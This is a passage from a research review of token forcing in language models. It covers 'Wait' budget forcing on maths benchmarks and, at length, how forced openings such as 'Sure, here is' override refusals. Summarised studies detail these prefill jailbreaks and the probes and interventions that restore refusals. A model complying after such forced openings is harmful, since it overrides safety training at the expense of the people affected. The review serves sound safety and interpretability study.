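| Model and test | Nothing forced | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, school maths | 78.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| Qwen 7B, school maths | 88.8% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama 8B, school maths | 78.4% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
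| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 38.4% | 41.3% |

All three models learned to reason from R1's text, as Wu's R1-distill-Qwen-32B did, yet "Wait" improved each of them on school maths. Wu's result therefore doesn't show that the word fails on distilled models in general. On AIME, "Wait" mostly made little difference here too. Ringel and colleagues point out that the models already wrote at length on these problems, which left little of the token limit for a forced continuation.

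"Hmm" worked about as well as "Wait", and "Alternatively" usually worked less well. The explicit instruction "Critique your previous step and try again" hardly helped, and it lowered the smallest model's score on school maths from 78.1% to 76.1%. If "Wait" worked as an instruction to look for mistakes, a clearer instruction should have worked better. The result fits Tsui's suggestion that "Wait" works through associations learned in training.

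The learned token also seems to have corrected errors fairly selectively. For the smallest model on school maths, about 7% of all cases were wrong without the token and right with it, while about 2% went the other way. Given 78% accuracy at the start, the model repaired roughly a third of its errors and spoiled only about 3% of its right answers. Forcing a model to continue therefore need not flip right and wrong answers at equal rates. Since training changed only one embedding, the mathematical ability must already have been in the frozen weights, as the latent-ability view predicts. The trained embedding needn't match any real word, though, so in that respect it is closer to a steering vector than to "Wait".

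Some of the apparent benefit of forcing "Wait" comes from the format of the answer. Many tests accept an answer only if the model puts it in a box, and Ringel and colleagues used a second model to recognise correct answers without one. With strict scoring, "Wait" lowered the smallest model's accuracy on school maths from 66.0% to 62.9%. With the more lenient scoring used in the table above, it raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.1%. Formatting could also account for part of the gain that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured, since they accepted only correct answers inside special tags.

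### When training has already shortened the reasoning

Newer work tests "Wait" on models that have learned to stop early. Reinforcement learning usually limits how much a model may write during training, to save money, and an answer left unfinished at the limit gets no reward. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, found that models carry this limit over into later use. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on maths problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems with the same limit, the trained model scored 34.8 points higher than the original. When both models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the trained model scored 30.2 points lower and wrote only about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with about 27,000 for the original.

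If the training had only masked the model's ability to reason at length, stopping it from finishing might bring that ability back. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the trained model's final answer and appended "Wait", up to four times, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Its accuracy didn't change on AIME problems, but rose by 2.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 5.0 on a programming test. With the limit at 4,000 tokens, the same intervention lowered AIME accuracy by 36.1 points, presumably because the extra text left no room for a final answer.

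Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that the training compressed the model's reasoning and didn't merely teach it to stop early. They may be right, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The forced continuations added only about 2,700 tokens, while the original model wrote about 22,000 more than the trained one. The trained model evidently tried to finish again soon after each "Wait". It may have lost the ability to reason at length, or "Wait" may be too weak to bring that ability out. Either way, four forced interruptions didn't remove the model's trained tendency to finish quickly.

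Forcing the original model to stop reasoning helped a lot. When it reached 4,000 tokens without answering, the researchers closed its reasoning and cued an answer, which raised accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME problems and 56.2 points on the science questions. The model had evidently worked out many of those answers but not yet given them. This supports Wu's reading of the original s1 curve, because much of what looks like better reasoning at higher token limits can simply be a model getting the chance to finish.

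### Where a forced "Wait" helps

According to the flip formula, "Wait" raises accuracy when (1 − a) · r is greater than a · d. The most obvious condition is that the model has enough wrong answers to fix, since a model with few has little to gain and a lot to lose. But this isn't sufficient. R1-distill-Qwen-32B had 20 wrong answers in Wu's test and repaired none of them, and several models in the other studies had even more room to improve on AIME problems but hardly did. The model also has to be able to fix the errors it makes, which is more common in school maths than in competition problems.

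Uncertainty looks like a second condition, but it may largely be the first in another form. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured it by entropy, which at each step is

H = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. For the most uncertain fifth of Qwen2.5-1.5B's maths answers, forced reconsideration raised accuracy by 15.4 points, compared with 5.8 points for the rest. But the uncertain answers were also wrong more often, with 19.7% right at the start against 35.9%. If the flip rates were the same in both groups, at the 23.3% and 22.8% worked out above, the gains would be about 14 and 7 points. Those are close to the real ones.

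The researchers' regression, which controlled for the problem and whether the first answer was right, supports this. Uncertainty had no clear effect on maths accuracy after the cue for either Qwen model, and a slightly negative one for Llama. A smaller test with the three alternative cues found a strong effect, so the question isn't settled. Uncertainty is still useful in practice, because software can measure it without knowing the right answer and then add "Wait" only to the answers most likely to be wrong.

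The type of model matters at least as much. Forcing "Wait" can help most when a model seldom checks its work unprompted, like the chat models in Tsui's experiments. A model trained to reason at length has usually done its checking before the software intervenes. A larger or better-trained model may still respond badly, as Llama 3.1-8B did where a smaller Qwen model gained. *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, by Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, tests budget forcing on several model families and with other keywords, and also reports that it helps in some cases but not in others. Anyone who wants to use it on a new model therefore needs to count how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong on problems with known answers, and compare the results with what the same amount of computation achieves without the word.

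## What remains inside the model when a forced opening overrides a refusal?

When a forced opening such as "Sure, here is" turns a refusal into compliance, the model's text no longer shows how the model classifies the request. Its activations may still encode that the request is harmful, which would suggest that the opening changed only surface behaviour. Or the opening may have changed the classification too. Several groups have examined activations during forced answers, and their results mostly suggest that the information survives, although the most striking number among them is very weak evidence.

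### Recognising harm and refusing

A model's representations of harm and of an upcoming refusal are hard to tell apart, because models usually refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) computed a "refusal direction" using a common method for making steering vectors, subtracting chat models' average activations on harmless requests from their average activations on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But since the models normally refused nearly all the harmful requests, the direction could represent the harm, the upcoming refusal, or some mixture of the two.

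In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Harmful requests that the model would accept therefore fell among the accepted harmless ones at that later token.

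For causal evidence, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. The models usually answered "No". Adding a harmfulness direction, taken from the last instruction token, tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers conclude that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgement of the request.

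The change to "Certainly" is persuasive, but the unchanged "No" is weaker evidence because "No" is a refusal-like word. A direction that promotes such words would promote "No" however the model classified the request. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary raised a related doubt, that a real refusal would decline to answer the question at all. They replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words directly.

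The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the two are most alike around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and nearly independent in its late layers. They studied attacks that rewrite the user's request. Rewording the request lowered the harmfulness reading before the model began its response, whereas giving the model a persona lowered only the refusal reading. A forced prefix can't lower either reading at that point, because it comes after the request.

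### A reading that the prefix cannot reach

The most detailed account so far is Kwon (2026), *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests in a test set, but only 3% of them when its replies were forced to begin with "Sure, here is". Kwon trained a probe on ordinary requests to detect harmfulness from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe's average score was 0.975 on the harmful requests that the model complied with after the forced opening, and 0.055 on harmless requests. Three other models, with 1.7 to 3.8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.91 to 0.98.

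The 0.975 is almost no evidence that the model recognises harm and complies anyway. The probe reads a token that comes before the forced words, so its score has to be the same with and without them. Even if the prefix removed all information about harm from the rest of the computation, the score would still be 0.975. Kwon acknowledges this. The paper also gives a score of 0.966 for refused requests, but the model refused almost nothing with the prefix, so that figure comes from the harmful requests without it and was almost certain to be close to 0.975.

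The architecture doesn't guarantee that the harm reading affects what the model does next. Kwon tested this with a weaker opening, after which the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. Kwon measured how well the harm score separated the two groups using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused request has a higher score than a randomly chosen accepted one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score is useless, and 1 means it is perfect. The harm score's AUC was 0.63 at a layer fixed in advance and 0.72 at the best layer, while the length of the request and its number of alarming words did no better than chance. So the reading seems to matter somewhat when the forced words leave the outcome open. But 70 requests is a small sample, and choosing the best layer afterwards biases the higher figure upward.

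According to Zhao and colleagues, a model represents its coming refusal at the last prompt token, so Kwon's probe might have learned to detect that refusal instead of harm. The best evidence against this comes from another of Kwon's experiments, on harmless requests with alarming wording. The model refused 59% of them, yet the probe's average score was only about 0.23. A probe for coming refusals should have scored them much higher. The probe does depend on phrasing, though, since it averaged 0.97 on harmful requests from the collection it was trained on and 0.49 on harmful requests from another.

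### What brings the refusal back

To find out where the refusal gets lost, Kwon changed the model's computation after the forced words and counted how often refusals returned. These are the main results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, each with a control:

| Intervention during the forced answer | Refusals | Refusals with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation at the start of the answer with an average from harmful requests | about 100% | about 100%, with an average from harmless requests |
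| Add the harm direction | 48% | 14%, with random directions |
| Add the difference between a refusing and a complying state | 74% | 0%, with a random vector |
| Cut early attention to the forced words | 24% | 1%, with as much attention cut elsewhere |

The comparison with the harmless average shows that the 100% in the top row does not prove that restoring the harm signal restores the refusal. Any replacement of this kind disrupts the forced answer so badly that the model falls back on refusing.

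Adding only the harm direction passed its control comparison with random directions, although random directions occasionally did well too, restoring up to 60% of refusals. Kwon then added the harm direction to different parts of a window covering the forced words and the next 18 tokens. Adding it over the first half of the window restored 42% of refusals, about as many as adding it everywhere (41%). Adding it over the second half restored 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at a single token at the onset restored 9%. The failure therefore occurs early in the answer but isn't confined to the first word.

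When Kwon added the direction only to tokens that the model had written itself, and not to the forced words, at most 3% of refusals returned. To restore more refusals, the addition has to alter the activations of the forced words and then continue for several tokens. This is closer to changing how the model processes "Sure, here is" in the first place, so the result doesn't show that the model would refuse if it noticed the harm in what it was writing.

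The 74% comes from a richer vector. Kwon averaged the activations from early in ordinary refusals, subtracted the corresponding average for forced answers, and added the difference to forced answers on 100 new requests. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%, so the vector doesn't make the model refuse everything. But activations recorded while a model writes a refusal also carry information about the refusal's wording, so adding the vector may push the model towards an apology as much as towards a different assessment of the request.

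The attention experiment is the most informative about how the forced words keep affecting the answer. When Kwon stopped the early part of the answer from attending to them, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful procedural content fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking this attention later in the answer changed almost nothing.

Kwon then repeated the cut on the base model, which has no safety training for a prefix to suppress. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while cutting an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. So the forced words sustain the harmful answer in much the same way when there is no trained refusal to override. This suggests that the effect comes from ordinary text continuation, which Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency, rather than a special mechanism that disables safety training.

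Safety training partly determines what happens once that hold weakens. The cut made the compliant continuation less probable. In the chat model, 24% of that lost probability went to refusal words, compared with 3% in the base model. Kwon can't tell whether this is a suppressed refusal returning or just the model's default.

The results replicate only partly in a larger model. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the same cut reduced harmful content from 68% to 30%, against 66% with the control. The chat version resisted the prefix better and still refused 24% of requests. Cutting its attention to the forced words removed the remaining harmful content but didn't bring back refusals (20% with the cut, 24% without). The cut therefore reduced harmful content at both sizes but restored refusals only in the smaller model. Kwon also tested a 14-billion-parameter model, whose refusals fell from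 100% to 15%, but didn't repeat these interventions on it. The numbers may not carry over to models of the size that companies now deploy.

Kwon counts refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss a refusal in unusual words or count a harmful answer as a refusal because it opens with an apology. Of 50 forced answers checked, 48 contained no refusal phrase, and 45 of those were judged harmful when read manually, so the main result holds. But with the harm direction added, many answers without a refusal phrase were evasive nonsense, so the 42% figure probably understates how often the intervention prevented harm.

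### Following the signals through the forced words

Kwon's probe stops at the end of the prompt. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, followed harmfulness and refusal through the forced words and into the free text, using a recent tool called the Jacobian lens. Activations in a middle layer aren't in a form that corresponds directly to words. The lens estimates how a small change to them would affect the last layer. For each layer it computes

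J = average of ∂h′ / ∂h,

where h is the activation at one token in that layer and h′ is the last-layer activation at the same token or a later one. The average runs over a large amount of ordinary text. Multiplying an activation by J, and passing the result through the model's output layer, gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. These are the words that the activation tends to promote, immediately or further on. After a harmful request, for instance, "sorry" might rank high before the model has written anything.

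Yang and colleagues used the lens to turn lists of words into directions, with "sorry", "cannot" and the like for refusal, and "illegal", "dangerous" and so on for harmfulness. They standardised each reading c as

z = (c − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for ordinary answers to harmless prompts. A score of 0 is typical of a harmless conversation.

Both readings weakened as the model processed more forced words. The refusal reading fell faster and, by the end of the prefix, reached the level seen with harmless requests. The harmfulness reading stayed above its harmless level and remained detectable while the model wrote its own continuation. During that continuation, the refusal reading recovered more strongly when the forced opening had failed to produce compliance.

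They then tested whether the lost refusal signal matters, by pushing the activations back along the refusal directions wherever the reading was too low. The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests that led to harmful answers after a forced opening. A classifier judged the content, so these results don't depend on stock phrases:

| Model | No intervention | Random directions | Refusal directions |
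|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 45.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 34.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The direction of the push clearly matters on three models, but on Gemma 4 a random push worked just as well, so that result isn't evidence about refusal in particular. The method also does more than restore the original signal, because its target was two or three times the higher of the refusal and harmfulness readings at the assistant header. It shows that a strong enough push towards refusal overrides the prefix, but not that the model would refuse if its original signal had merely survived.

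### Is the harm signal intact or fading?

Kwon calls the harm representation intact, while Yang and colleagues report that it weakens. Both can be right because they measured it at different points in the text. The representation must be intact at the prompt, but it can weaken at the forced words and after them.

How much it really fades is less clear. Kwon also measured the harm direction where the answer begins, and the reading fell from 2.80 in ordinary refusals to 0.22 after "Sure, here is". But a forced opening about a fun fact, which doesn't even agree to the request, lowered it further, to −0.82, so a reading at a forced token evidently depends a good deal on the token itself. Some of the decline Yang and colleagues found may have the same cause, because they compare their readings with ordinary harmless answers, not with harmless requests followed by the same forced words. The wording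 alone would probably lower the refusal reading in particular, since an eager opening is so unlike "sorry" and "cannot".

Chua and colleagues found something different in answers to rewritten requests. For two of three kinds of attack, both the harmfulness and refusal signals returned strongly during the answer, too late to stop it. They measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, and built their directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of answers rather than from lists of words. These differences in method may explain the disagreement. No one seems to have applied both methods to the same forced answers.

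A related case suggests that the refusal signal can stay low from the beginning. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about hazardous knowledge, as open questions or as multiple choice with an instruction to reply with a letter. For open questions that the model usually refused, the similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. When the same questions were multiple choice, the similarity was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts, and the model almost never refused. Switching off the parts of the model that favour the answer letters raised the probability of a word that opens refusals, but only from under 1% to about 5%.

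The instruction here is in the prompt rather than in a forced prefix, so it can affect every later reading. But the result fits the idea that a strong expectation about the next token competes with refusing. The evidence from a second model, Qwen3-8B, was only suggestive.

### Putting the assistant header back

If forced words only make the model continue the answer they began, interrupting their effect should bring the refusal back without any new argument against complying. Inserting a new assistant header does bring it back, even though the header adds no content and only changes the model's position in the conversation.

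*Any-Depth Alignment* tested much longer prefixes than "Sure, here is". The researchers cut harmful answers off at various lengths, placed them in the model's turn, and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal. With 25 tokens of a harmful answer, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in the tested models, except some with deeper safety training. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens and between 0 and 15% with longer prefixes.

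They then inserted a fresh assistant header after the harmful text. Gemma-2-9B, with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already written, had refused at most 1.3% of requests on each of four test sets. With the header it refused 79% to 94%. Claude Sonnet 4 returned to at least 90% at every depth up to 2,500 tokens. (The interface to Claude doesn't let anyone insert a bare header, so the researchers added another assistant message containing only the word "assistant".)

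These figures again rely on stock phrases, but Yang and colleagues got a similar result with their content classifier. Inserting the header after 500 forced tokens cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful continuations from 90.4% to 6.4% on one test set. It worked less well on Qwen3-8B, where the rate was still between 5% and 33%, depending on the test set.

They also found that inserting the header every 25 tokens made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 40.8% of alarmingly worded but harmless requests, compared with 7.6% normally. *Any-Depth Alignment* had reported this side effect as small. When a different language model did the judging, the figures were 11.6% and 6.8%, so part of the increase is an artefact of scoring, but not all of it. A fresh header seems to make the model more likely to refuse whether or not the text is harmful.

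We would expect this if safety training concentrates refusals at the start of the model's turn. The header then returns the model to the one place where it has learned to refuse, much as Tsui's models corrected an error more readily from a new turn. On this reading, the model keeps its disposition to refuse through thousands of tokens of harmful text, but shows it only at the start of a turn.

The harmful text itself also seems to contribute. The researchers trained probes on the header's activations, and these separated harmful from harmless answers more cleanly as the answers got longer. Across a wide range of models, the probes classified held-out examples with over 99.5% accuracy. Probes on the last ordinary token of the answer did consistently worse, and the two kinds of answer became harder to tell apart at that token as the answers got longer. This fits a signal that fades over the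 course of the answer but that the model can still assemble when it reaches a header.

One reason for caution about the 99.5% is that all the harmful answers in the training data came from a single GPT model that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, while the harmless ones came from other sources. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the corrupted model's style. The same model also wrote the long harmful prefixes used in the tests, so the probes' near-perfect results there don't rule out this explanation.

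Better evidence comes from attacks through the user's message, where the tested model writes the harmful answer itself. Stopping Gemma-2-9B whenever the probe detected harm reduced successful attacks from 76.5% to 2.0% on average. The probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of harmless requests with alarming wording. A probe that had learned only the corrupted model's style should have failed these tests.

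### One refusal direction or many?

Later findings on Arditi and colleagues' single refusal direction are mixed. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, missing abilities and unclear requests. The directions differed, but steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing requests the model should refuse and refusing ones it shouldn't. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can produce refusals, according to a survey passage in *Minionese* (2026).

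Kwon looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates refusal from compliance among harmful requests with the same forced opening. The best single direction reached an AUC of 0.73, while a probe using the whole activation vector reached about 0.85. Adding such a direction during forced answers brought back almost no refusals. In one of the other models, a single direction did as well as the full probe, so the result may not generalize.

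These findings conflict less than a reader might expect from the papers' titles. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so their direction includes whatever marks a request as harmful, which Kwon deliberately removed from the comparison. A direction can cause a model to refuse without determining which requests it refuses.

Attempts to use such directions support this. When Kwon added the harm direction at every token, including the request, refusals of harmful requests rose to 58%, but refusals of harmless ones rose to 40%. Adding it only to the answer gave 48% and 12%. Yang and colleagues avoid most needless refusals by first checking the readings at the assistant header and intervening only if the request looks risky there. That check makes the method selective, because the intervention alone would make the model more likely to refuse any request.

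### Does the model use the signal?

A probe can find information that doesn't affect what a model does. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that harmful intent is readable in 12 models from four families, including base models, ordinary chat models, and chat models altered to remove their refusals. Neither the base models nor the altered ones routinely refuse, so the signal can't by itself be a decision to refuse or a reliable cause of one. Representing what a request is about helps a model predict text, whether or not the model refuses harmful requests.

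*Any-Depth Alignment* reports a similar case. In a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, inserting the header restored far fewer refusals than in other models, yet a probe on the header still detected almost all the harmful answers. The model's internal state contained information about harm, but the model mostly failed to act on it, even from the position where refusing is easiest. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that training models to accept harmful instructions barely changed how the models represented harm internally.

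In models that do refuse, three results suggest that the information has some influence. It helped to predict which requests Kwon's model refused after a weak opening. Adding it back restored some refusals, and adding it to a harmless request changed the answer to a direct question about harm. These effects are partial, and the last two come from changing the model's activations, which shows what a signal can do more clearly than what it normally does.

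Calling it a judgement therefore seems fair for an ordinary chat model at the start of its turn, where harm readings and refusals are closely connected. A few tokens into a forced answer, the same information is still available but has little effect on the next word. A sharper test would be to remove the harm information from the activations at the request, insert a fresh header after a forced answer, and check whether the refusal still returns. Neither Kwon nor Yang and colleagues ran that experiment, so the returning refusal could be due more to the header than to anything the model had retained about the request.

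## Does the model keep to the forced stance or return to its own?

When a model goes back to refusing after a forced answer, it is hard to tell a lasting disposition from a trained habit of refusing at the start of a turn. A preference for tea over coffee is easier to interpret because neither choice is harmful. If a model is forced to start arguing for coffee and still ends up choosing tea, safety training is an unlikely explanation.

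### Forcing a harmless preference

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,527 either-or preference questions, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. GPT-5 wrote the questions and seven paraphrases of each. The researchers kept a question for a model only if the model made the same choice all seven times. Without this filter, a model that chose at random would seem to return to its own preference half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 was consistent on 652 questions, and the other seven models were consistent on between 346 and 673.

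The researchers then inserted text arguing for the option the model didn't prefer. In one version, they gave the model a few sentences of reasoning that broke off mid-sentence. In another, they forced roughly the first 25 words of the answer. In the third, they made up a complete earlier answer, and the user then asked for one final choice. For Claude, they put the inserted reasoning in a visible "thinking" block in the answer, because its real reasoning can't be prefilled.

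They measured resistance by whether the model's final position differed from the one in the inserted text. For detection, they asked the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They scored detection by

balanced accuracy = ½ · [P("not me" | inserted text) + P("me" | own text)],

so a model that always gives the same reply scores 50%.

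With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 67.6%. It raised no false alarms, so it must have caught about 35% of the insertions ((35.2% + 100%) / 2 = 67.6%). It flagged a similar share of forced answer openings, but only 9% of made-up earlier answers. With inserted reasoning, it returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases, although this figure includes answers that only hedged.

These detection rates depend heavily on how the model is questioned. Opus 4.5 caught far more of the inserted reasoning, up to 95%, when the researchers let it reason before replying or described how prefilling works. It caught less when the question didn't mention tampering. The 35% rate therefore understates what the model can detect, but probably overstates how often it would mention tampering unprompted.

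### Noticing without resisting, and the reverse

Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

| Where the inserted text was | Flagged it but kept to its stance | Left its stance without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Across all eight models, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

This is partly because the question about tampering came after the model had made its choice, so the model could follow a forced opening to the end and identify it as foreign only when asked. Resistance can also make detection easier. If an earlier answer favours pop music and the new one favours lo-fi, the contradiction suggests tampering. Opus 4.5 cited a contradiction in about half of its explanations for flagging an earlier turn.

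The two also respond to different features of the text. To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its arguments and conclusion. They also inserted text that argued for the model's own preference. They report each effect as an odds ratio, the factor by which the change multiplies the odds.

For Opus 4.5, another model's wording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 10% to about 34%. Arguing against the model's preference multiplied them by only 1.7. The two other Claude models showed the same pattern, but Gemini 3 Flash's detection depended on the direction of the argument, and the wording made no measurable difference.

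The direction of the argument had a large effect on resistance in all eight models, with odds ratios from 6.5 to 32.4. The highest ratio, for Opus 4.5, would raise a resistance rate of 3% to 50%. The wording had small effects, which raised resistance in some models and lowered it in others.

The Claude models flagged many insertions even in the control, where the text argued for what they already preferred, so detection isn't just a reaction to an uncharacteristic opinion. This control is less informative about resistance. A model that recognised the text as foreign and ignored it would still make its usual choice, which would count as going along with the text. Measured resistance would therefore depend on the direction of the argument even if every return to the usual preference came from recognising the insertion.

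Rephrasing, the better test, made Opus 4.5 much more likely to flag the text but hardly more likely to resist it, so explicit recognition can't be the main cause of resistance. The strength of the preference seems to matter more. When Wang and colleagues added back the questions that Opus 4.5 had answered less consistently, resistance rose steeply with consistency, while detection stayed about the same.

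Insertions were harder to detect when each model wrote them itself after seeing five of its own ordinary answers. Detection by Opus 4.5 fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning and from 35% to zero for inserted answer openings, while resistance fell by less. Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of insertions in pirate dialect, but DeepSeek V3 flagged none even of these.

### What does the model compare the words with?

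A model asked about its earlier words could judge them from the text alone, by estimating how likely it was to write them. It could also use its activations from before the forced words, which carry information about what it was going to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these two methods.

Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey forced the model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and in the next turn asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually called it an accident.

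Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding a vector for "bread" to the activations at the tokens of the sentence before the forced word. Lindsey made the vector by recording the activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. With the vector added, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

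The text was the same with and without the vector, so a model that judged only from the text should have given the same reply. A vector for another random word was less effective, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would work. Adding the "bread" vector after the forced word didn't have a similar effect. Lindsey concludes that the model checks its output against its earlier intention, meaning its own prediction of what it would say.

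"Intention" may be too specific. The vector could also have made the model represent the sentence as related to bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable association whether or not the model had planned to say it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but a model can do that while representing the topic wrongly. The experiment does show that the reply depends on earlier activations as well as on the words.

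Lindsey shows the drop in disavowals only in a chart and gives no number in the text. The paper's success rate of about 20% is from a different test, in which Opus 4.1 had to notice and name a concept that Lindsey had injected into its activations. Injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers in that test and just over halfway in the "bread" test, so the two tests probably rely on different mechanisms. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reproduced the 20% with Llama 3.1 8B, but found that small changes to the question's format made performance collapse.

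*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injected concepts, but questions whether this amounts to self-knowledge. Models may represent their own states, or they may only react to something irregular and then report it. A reaction to irregularity alone doesn't explain the "bread" result, because the matching word worked better than a random one. But a mechanism that measures how well a word fits the preceding activations would explain it, without the model representing its own state as such.

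Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a comparison in Llama-3.1-70B. Asked to think of a food and describe it, the model had largely settled on one before writing its first word. They then forced the answer to begin with another food, as in "Haggis is", and asked the model at the end whether someone had prefilled its opening. In five of the eight topics they tried, openings of 4 to 15 tokens led it to say yes with probabilities from 0.56 to 0.99.

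They then replaced what the model had stored about the user's message with what it would have stored if the user had asked for a description of haggis. The probability of reporting a prefill fell below 0.01 in four of the five subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had chosen its own topic, a mismatched replacement could also make it report a prefill that had never happened.

This shows that the model compares its answer with something stored at the user's message, but that could be the request rather than a plan. "Haggis is" is a natural opening if the user asked about haggis, and the replacement changed the stored information about whether they had.

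The replacement worked even when it came after the model's answer, just before its verdict. So the model seems to make the comparison when asked, and need not make it while writing. If Claude works similarly, that would help explain why Opus 4.5 followed many openings that it later flagged.

A forced topic made the model less certain of its next words for the rest of the answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of this kind of uncertainty to an internal measure of how surprising each token is. That measure did not affect the model's explicit verdict. A model can thus respond to off-policy text differently while writing than when asked about it.

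### Misleading clues in longer transcripts

Short preference questions leave few clues about who wrote the text. Longer transcripts contain many more, but models often rely on the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues collected 17,835 transcripts of harmless chats, office-style tasks and software repairs, and asked models whether they had written the assistant's part.

How well the models recognised their own writing depended on the material and on the wording of the question. With one version of the question, Opus 4.5 scored 80.0% on software repairs but 52.3% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41.0% on repairs and 74.0% on chats. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its score on repairs fell to 52.2%, although reasoning had helped it with the preference questions. A general ability to recognise a model's own writing should produce more stable scores.

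Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had worked, although success was a misleading clue to authorship. When Gemini was shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it wrote that it remembered the whole thinking process. Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned almost all the repairs it was shown, including most of its own successful ones.

Another clue came from tags that the testing software had added to messages written by GPT-5.2. The models could see these tags, but people using the usual transcript viewer couldn't. Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, and removing them changed its attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points. A model can therefore correctly deny writing a message because of a formatting error.

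To control for such differences, the researchers gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, with some assistant turns replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUC of 0.80. But when the researchers simply asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacements, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

### Disowning a harmful answer

Recognising a forced opening matters most when it has produced something harmful. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced openings on the replies of ten open-weight chat models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to 1,085 harmful requests. They then asked each model Lindsey's question of whether it had meant to say that. Where the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models answered that they had meant it 25.3% of the time on average.

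That figure is hard to interpret alone, since a model that disowned everything would score a perfect zero. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compare it with how often the model stands by its unforced answers:

recognition gap = P(claims the answer | unforced) − P(claims the answer | forced).

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74.1 points. It claimed 86.8% of its unforced answers and 12.7% of its forced ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

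In these cases the unforced answer was typically a refusal and the forced one harmful, so a model that stood by refusals and disowned harmful text would have a large gap without recognising who wrote either. To separate authorship from harm, the researchers forced harmless openings unrelated to the request. The gap almost vanished for the Qwen models, which suggests that they were reacting to harm. For the two larger Gemma models it was at least as large as before, so they were probably reacting to something else, perhaps the mismatch between the opening and the request.

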